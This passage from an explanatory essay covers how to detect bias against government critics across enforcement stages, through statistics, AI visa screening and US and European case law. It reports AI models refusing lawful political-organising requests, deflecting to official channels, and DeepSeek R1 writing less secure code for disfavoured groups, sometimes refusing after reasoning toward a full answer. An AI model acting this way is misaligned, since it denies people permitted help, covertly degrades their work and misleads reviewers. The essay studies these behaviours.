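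$$\text{others: } 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\% \qquad \text{critics: } 0.2 \times 1 = 20\%$$

Critics are five times as likely as other people to face a sanction. The second check, which the agency may have added to protect people from mistakes by the first, has protected everyone except critics.

Turning a score into a decision can also enlarge a small difference between groups. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. If the company trains a model to predict hiring from gender alone, then hires everyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%, it will hire every man and no women. Real scores vary more within each group, so the effect would normally be less extreme, and a cut-off can sometimes shrink a gap. An auditor therefore needs both the scores and the decisions.

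The stages are most likely to share mistakes when one model investigates, judges and hears appeals. If the model misreads a critic's letter as an admission of guilt during the investigation, it may misread it the same way on appeal. A low reversal rate would then not show that the penalties were right, just as it did not when biased reviewers left 30 wrong penalties in place.

Using another company's model for appeals should help, but different models can share a bias. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found that a defendant's wealth significantly affected the sentences proposed by 10 of 13 models. A better safeguard is to have people who haven't seen the model's decisions review a random sample of appeals, as outside experts could do to check human reviewers.

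The same problem arises when a language model grades the results of a bias test. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps one country for another in questions about international conflicts, used a grader from a company whose models it was not testing. Two people also assessed 50 pairs of answers without seeing the grader's scores.

### Tests that vary politics

Few experiments have tested how AI systems treat critics in enforcement decisions, and the closest ones differ in important ways from decisions a regulator would make. Asking a model for its political opinions is a poor substitute for such experiments. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that the answers partly reflect the model's inference about who is asking. A model could also treat every taxpayer alike whatever opinions it expresses about taxes.

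Hu and colleagues studied something closer to a legal decision by having models propose sentences in criminal cases. They changed one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. The details included the defendant's political background, which isn't the same as having criticised the government. With the models set to minimise randomness, 14 of 15 showed more significant biases across all the details than chance would explain. But the proposed sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so these models were unfit to pass sentence regardless of bias. Most were also small or medium-sized, and newer models have since surpassed them.

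In these results, models whose answers varied more at random showed fewer significant biases, probably because the noise hid them. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also showed more bias. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model can learn bias from past decisions. An agency that judged its system by how well it matched officials' past decisions could therefore favor a system that copies their treatment of critics.

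Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, varied political opinion itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and changed whether the person supported or opposed the government, and whether they wanted to express a view or organise other people. The four Chinese-developed models in the main comparison refused these shares of the requests in English:

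| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express a view | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help to oppose the government raised the refusal rate by about 15 percentage points on average, and asking for help to organise others raised it by 27. Models from US companies hardly ever refused to help someone express a view, but they also refused to help organise against the government about 14 points more often than they refused to help organise in support of it. Liu and colleagues can't say whether the differences came from regulation, training data or general caution.

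These models were deciding whether to help someone, not whether to punish them, so the result would matter most to an authority that used a chatbot to help people file complaints or appeals. A critic who got no help might never file one, and the appeal records would not show why. Counting only open refusals could also miss the problem. In 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, the models avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by pointing the person to official channels.

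Worse treatment can be harder still to see when the system appears to do what it was asked. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike added irrelevant phrases about the customer, such as "run by Uyghurs", in 121 combinations, and ran each combination five times per task. Without any added phrase, 19% of the programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases it had planned a full answer in its reasoning before refusing, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it answered.

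CrowdStrike sells security software, so it benefits from publicity about insecure code. The Tibet figure is also one of 121 figures and rests on 250 programs, and a result picked out for being large tends to overstate the true effect. But CrowdStrike also reports significantly worse code for mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A language model graded the programs, and it agreed with a human on whether they were vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have led the model to associate these groups with something negative. The study compared groups that the Chinese government disfavours, whether or not the imagined customer had criticised anyone.

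### AI screening of visa holders

The US government has reportedly used AI to find speech by visa holders, which officials then acted on. In 2025 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrest and deportation of non-citizen students and academics for pro-Palestinian advocacy. According to Global Freedom of Expression (2025), they alleged that a social media surveillance programme called "Catch and Revoke" used AI to flag speech critical of Israel, and that the people it flagged faced arrest, visa loss and deportation.

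The government relies on the Immigration and Nationality Act, which, according to Higher Ed Dive, lets the Secretary of State revoke a student's visa and treat the student as deportable if their statements or associations "compromise a compelling United States foreign policy interest". The government also argued that immigration law prevented the courts from reviewing the policy, but the court rejected that argument.

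On 30 September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that revoking visas or deporting people because of their viewpoint violated the First Amendment (Free Speech Center, *AAUP v. Rubio*). In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the organisations that had sued. If the government takes immigration action against a member, the court will presume it was retribution for their speech unless the government presents clear evidence to the contrary (AIP, *International students and freedom of speech, 2*). In late August 2026 another judge ruled against the government in a case brought by Stanford University's student newspaper and a student with a visa (NOTUS, *Judge Rules Rubio’s Efforts to Deport Students Violated Their Right*).

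These rulings concern whether officials may punish such speech, not how the screening worked. Duke Law reports that officials used groups such as Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel, to flag more than 5,000 people. If the names came from an outside list, most of the selection happened before any government software read a post, and a paired test of the software wouldn't detect it. Duke Law also cites reports that the government revoked more than 300 student visas in the first half of 2025. The two figures may not cover the same people, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reliable revocation rate.

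*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), an experiment with AI immigration decisions, found that most nationalities made no significant difference to the choices of OpenAI's GPT models. The experiment didn't vary the applicants' political opinions, so it can't show how such a model would treat a student who had criticised Israel.

In a paired test of the visa screening, a researcher could take one post and change only the country it criticised. If the software flagged the post about Israel and ignored the same words about another country, the researcher would know that it was selecting by subject. If officials had instructed it to do so, the instruction would be better evidence than the test. The test would be more useful for finding people whom the software flagged by mistake, such as a student journalist who had only quoted a protester. To count these people, a researcher would need the number of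 accounts the software read, the posts it flagged, and the cases that human reviewers dropped.

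## When a measured gap supports a finding of bias

A researcher who tests selection, investigation, penalties, processing time and appeals gets five results, and one of them may look like bias by chance even if the authority is fair. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With five independent tests of a fair authority, the chance of at least one false alarm is

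$$1 - 0.95^5 = 23\%$$

Demanding stronger evidence at each stage prevents false alarms, but it makes a bias that is small everywhere easier to miss. If an authority is 20% harsher on critics at each of five stages, and the effects multiply, critics bear about 2.5 times the burden:

$$1.2^5 \approx 2.5$$

### How many critics a study needs

Even a fairly large gap at one stage takes many cases to detect. Say an agency penalises 15% of the critics it investigates and 10% of the others. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call 80% power, the number of cases needed in each group is

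$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

The 1.96 holds false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

If critics make up 1% of the caseload, the agency would need 68,000 cases to supply 680 of them. Adding more people to the comparison group helps only up to a point. With an unlimited comparison group, the researcher would still need roughly 300 to 400 critics, and with 100 critics the study would detect the gap only about a third of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is weak evidence of fairness. The researcher should publish the confidence interval, so that readers can see how large a bias the data leave open. (Paired tests of an AI system avoid this shortage of critics.)

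### Testing the stages together

A joint test combines the evidence from all the stages. Imagine that critics fare 1.2 times as badly at each of five stages, and that the 95% confidence interval for each ratio runs from 0.95 to 1.52. No stage is significant alone, since each has a p-value of about .13. But adding the logarithms of the five ratios, each with a standard error of 0.12, gives

$$z = \frac{5 \times \ln 1.2}{0.12 \times \sqrt{5}} = 3.4 \qquad p \approx .0007$$

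The combined ratio is 2.5, with an interval from about 1.5 to 4.2. Five weak results in the same direction are strong evidence together.

The alternative is to test each stage separately and correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the five stages has to pass at 1%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Which approach works better depends on where the bias is. With the same standard errors as above, the chances of detecting it are:

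| Actual bias | Five corrected tests | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% harsher at every stage | 54% | 92% |
| 50% harsher at one stage only | 79% | 33% |

The joint test can also miss a bias completely if harsh selection and lenient fines cancel out. A test that adds the squares of the five z-scores avoids this, because gaps in opposite directions both count. In the example, it gives a p-value of about .04 instead of .0007, because squaring removes the information that all five gaps point the same way.

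Both joint tests assume that the errors at different stages are unrelated. But the same critics pass through several stages, and something the records omit, such as how cooperative they were, could affect their outcomes at each one. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the p-value of .0007 would rise to about .02. A researcher can allow for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of people, keeping each person's full record from selection to appeal, and recalculating the combined ratio each time.

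### Choosing the measures in advance

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the researcher counts every test. Five stages, four possible measures of each and three definitions of a critic make 60 combinations. If the 60 tests were independent, testing a fair authority would produce three false alarms on average, with only a 5% chance of none. Someone who reported only the most striking result could therefore make almost any authority look biased, and an authority that chose its own measures could make itself look fair.

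Before seeing any outcomes, researchers should therefore write down who counts as a critic, what the comparison group is, which measure they will use at each stage and how they will combine the results. If they find a pattern they had not planned to look for, they can test it on later cases.

How strongly a significant result supports a finding of bias also depends on how common bias is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agencies are 20% harsher on critics at every stage and the other 900 are fair. The joint test in the example would flag 92 of the biased agencies and 45 of the fair ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged agencies would be biased. If a researcher instead flagged any agency that failed at least one of five uncorrected tests, 86 biased agencies and 204 fair ones would be flagged, so most of the flagged agencies would be fair.

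If half of the agencies were biased, about 95% of those the joint test flags would be biased. Non-statistical evidence can justify assuming a starting rate that high. An email ordering inspectors to visit critics would justify it, and the sudden reopening of a closed case might.

### A fair total and a biased step

Courts also have to decide whether to judge each stage or the final result. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court case about race in employment, involved a written test that Connecticut required candidates for supervisory jobs to pass. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to reverse the gap, so that about 23% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates got promotions.

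The five-justice majority held that this final result didn't excuse the test. They reasoned that federal employment law protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that the promotions did nothing for the Black candidates the test had excluded. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills the job required.

Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused two kinds of claim. A person who alleges deliberate discrimination can complain about their own treatment, however the rest of the group was treated. But these candidates alleged disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule had harmed their group, and such a claim depends on group figures. Powell thought the employer should be able to answer with figures for the whole process. He also feared that employers would give up tests or start hiring by quota.

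The majority's reasoning seems stronger when different people pass through each stage, because a discount for one critic doesn't help another whom inspectors harass without cause. Powell's view is more persuasive when a later stage corrects the same person's treatment, such as when an appeal cancels an excessive fine entirely, though the critic has still lost time and legal fees. *Teal* isn't a direct precedent for critics, because it concerned disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent, while *Wayte* requires a critic who alleges selective prosecution to prove purpose as well as effect.

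### Similar people whom officials left alone

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the defendants' lawyers showed that all 24 crack cocaine cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991 involved Black defendants, but they had no figure for how many people, of any race, prosecutors could have charged. The U.S. Supreme Court held that to obtain the prosecutors' files, the defendants needed credible evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar defendants of other races but had not. This is the right comparison, but as in *Wayte*, the government holds the records needed to make it.

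The rules on arrests apply more directly to critics, because they cover people who say that police arrested them for their speech. *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) generally requires such a person to prove that the police lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. The exception is for people with objective evidence that police had not arrested others who behaved similarly but had not engaged in the same sort of speech. The Court gave the example of a vocal critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at a crossing where many people jaywalk but are rarely arrested.

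Sylvia Gonzalez, a former city council member in Texas, used this exception in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Trevino et al* (2024). She had campaigned to remove the city manager, and police arrested her for allegedly taking a government document, her own group's petition. Her survey of past cases in the county found nobody charged for similar conduct. The appeals court had wanted examples of people who mishandled a petition without being arrested. The Supreme Court called this demand for "virtually identical and identifiable comparators" excessive, as ABA Journal's *5th Circuit took ‘overly cramped view’ of precedent in retaliatory arrest suit* reported. It reasoned that if a law is old and the conduct isn't new, the fact that nobody has ever been arrested for it makes it more likely that officers have seen such conduct and chosen not to make an arrest.

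How much more likely depends on how common the conduct is. If 200 people had moved official papers in this way and police had arrested none, the true arrest rate would probably be below 1.5%, using a 95% confidence limit. If only three people had ever done it, the rate could be as high as 63%. The survey counted charges, not incidents, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth. Howe's *Supreme Court allows ex-council member’s retaliatory arrest lawsuit* reports that Justice Jackson stressed in a concurrence that other kinds of evidence can also satisfy the exception. Justice Thomas dissented because he thinks a plaintiff should always have to prove a lack of probable cause.

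*Gonzalez* makes it easier to sue over an arrest, but a defendant who wants a court to stop a prosecution must still meet the *Armstrong* standard.

### Ulterior purposes in European law

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments to restrict rights for purposes the Convention doesn't allow. The European Court of Human Rights therefore looks for a hidden purpose and does not need to measure a gap between groups. When an official has both a proper and an improper purpose, the Court has asked since *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) which one was predominant, judging by all the circumstances as they develop over time, according to Strasbourg Observers (2017). The Court also decided that these claims need no special standard of proof.

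Georgian prosecutors held former prime minister Vano Merabishvili in detention before trial. The European Court of Human Rights found that his detention was justified at first but later served mainly to extract information about other cases, including one against former president Mikheil Saakashvili (Civil.ge, *ECHR Grand Chamber Ruling into Merabishvili’s Pretrial Detention Case*). A study that examined only the decision to arrest him would have missed the violation, which arose while he was in custody.

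The Court also considers patterns. *Navalny v. Russia* (2018) concerned seven arrests of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny between 2012 and 2014. The Court found an ulterior purpose in two of them, partly because the police's reasons had become less plausible over time while the gatherings had become less disorderly. In *Aliyev v. Azerbaijan* (2018), the Court considered the detention of a human rights lawyer together with its earlier judgments about other activists and government critics, and found that the authorities were misusing criminal law against them.

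In both cases, the Court relied on how weak the official reasons were rather than on a statistical comparison group. Weak reasons are good evidence of bias if the authorities rarely arrest anyone on such grounds, but a police force that arrested everybody on flimsy grounds would produce the same series of cases. In *Navalny*, the change over time helps to answer this objection, because the same man can be compared with himself at different times.

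### Recent claims by US political figures

In the United States, a defendant can claim selective prosecution, meaning prosecutors spared similar people, or vindictive prosecution, meaning they brought charges to punish the defendant for exercising a legal right. According to Lawfare, a claim of vindictive prosecution requires either direct proof of retaliation or facts that create a "realistic likelihood" of it. Judges rarely accept either claim.

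Donald Trump lost such a claim, over the decision to charge him, in his federal election case in 2024, before he returned to office. Hunter Biden, whose father was then president, also lost in two federal courts that year, though much of his claim concerned the collapse of his plea deal. The Washington Times (2025) noted that defendants were by then using the same argument against Trump's own Justice Department.

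James Comey, a former FBI director and outspoken critic of Trump, faced three criminal cases between 2025 and 2026. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the first, along with a case against Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, because the prosecutor was unlawfully appointed. Both defendants had also asked for dismissal on the grounds of vindictive prosecution, but Fortune (2025) reported that those requests were still pending, so the dismissals are not findings of bias.

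The second case concerns a photograph of seashells arranged as "86 47", which prosecutors call a threat against Trump, the 47th president. Comey argued in *James B. Comey Jr.'s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026) that the prosecution was vindictive and selective. The court has moved his trial to February 2027, according to Public Radio East's *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed* (2026). As with Wayte's letters, the alleged crime and the alleged criticism are the same act. The most useful comparison would be with people who used "86" about other presidents.

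The third case, filed in October 2026, concerns a 2016 leak to the *New York Times*. Federal authorities had already investigated the leak twice and closed the second inquiry without charges in early 2020, according to Associated Press' *Lawyers for ex-FBI Director James Comey will ask a judge to block* (2026). The decision to revive an old case is evidence about selection, and it looks suspicious. But Comey and Trump had already fallen out when Trump's Justice Department closed that inquiry. Comey's criticism alone can't explain why the department charged him in 2026 and not in 2020, although its leaders may have become more willing to act on it.

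The order of events was clearer for Kilmar Abrego Garcia, an immigrant whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador. He isn't a political figure, but he won the kind of ruling that Comey wants. The government had closed its investigation of a 2022 traffic stop and reopened it only after his lawsuit over the deportation succeeded. Bloomberg Government's *Abrego Garcia Wins Dismissal of US Human-Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a judge dismissed the resulting charges as vindictive and found that the government would not have prosecuted him without the lawsuit. This evidence also concerned selection, and it needed no comparison group because the judge could compare how officials treated the same traffic stop before and after the lawsuit.

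Timing was central to the case of Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, two former FBI officials whom prosecutors accused of lying to Congress in 2023 about investigations of Hunter Biden. In November 2026 a magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, dismissed the complaint and called the case "weaponization". KJZZ's *Judge accuses DOJ of ‘weaponization,’ tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (2026) reports that the FBI's director ordered the investigation the day after a speech by Trump, and that prosecutors filed charges about two weeks before the midterm elections. Prosecutors used a criminal complaint, which is normally for urgent cases, but Faruqui saw no urgency except the election. He was deciding whether there was probable cause, not whether the defendants had proved vindictive prosecution, and the Justice Department could still seek an indictment.

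Faruqui's written opinion compared dismissal rates for cases charged by complaint. The government had dismissed 0.5% of these cases over ten years, but moved to dismiss 21% of those from an eight-week period when the National Guard was in Washington, according to The New Republic's *Judge Rips Into Trump DOJ for Blatant Election Interference Ploy*. The rise suggests that prosecutors were charging people too hastily. But the figures cover all complaints, so they are weak evidence of bias against critics. If prosecutors were hasty in general, that could even explain some of the errors in this case without any bias. The presidential speech and the date of the charges are better evidence of a political motive.

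### When discretion moves to another stage

Reforming a stage where bias was found may leave critics no better off, because restricting discretion at one stage can shift it to another. Criminologists call this the hydraulic displacement of discretion. In the critics-and-fines example, selection made critics' fines 1.27 times as high, and penalties multiplied them by another 1.5. If the agency adopted a fixed schedule of fines but its inspectors pursued more critics, until the selection factor reached 1.9, critics would pay as much as before, but a comparison of penalties alone would show no bias.

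In 1980 Minnesota introduced guidelines that limited judges' choice of sentence but left prosecutors free to decide what to charge and what bargains to offer. Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, compared felony cases from before and after the change to test whether prosecutors had started making the distinctions between defendants that judges no longer could. Miethe concluded that a shift of discretion to prosecutors was not inevitable and had not undone the reform. The study covered ordinary felony defendants, so it can't show what officials would do if they were determined to punish a critic.

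Few researchers have repeated the test, because data on charging and bargaining before conviction are scarce, as *Displaced Discretion* points out. A later comparison of counties in Maryland with King County, Washington, contradicted Miethe. Prosecutors in the Maryland counties more often let defendants charged with a felony plead guilty to a misdemeanour, but these bargains changed sentences more in King County, where the guidelines were stricter. Counting only the bargains would have wrongly suggested that prosecutors had more influence in Maryland.

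For example, if prosecutors in one county reduce 40% of charges and each reduction saves a defendant one month, bargaining shortens sentences by an average of 0.4 months. If prosecutors elsewhere reduce 10% of charges but each reduction saves 12 months, the average is 1.2 months, three times as much.

The two studies may disagree partly because their designs differ. Miethe followed one state through a reform, so lasting differences between places could not affect the result, but prosecutors may have needed years to adapt. The comparison of counties could capture long-run habits, but Maryland and Washington differ in more than their guidelines. A regulator's reform would be easier to judge if it began in some offices before others. Researchers could then measure critics' total burden, including inspection hours and waiting time, in both sets of offices, starting well before anyone announced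 the new rules.
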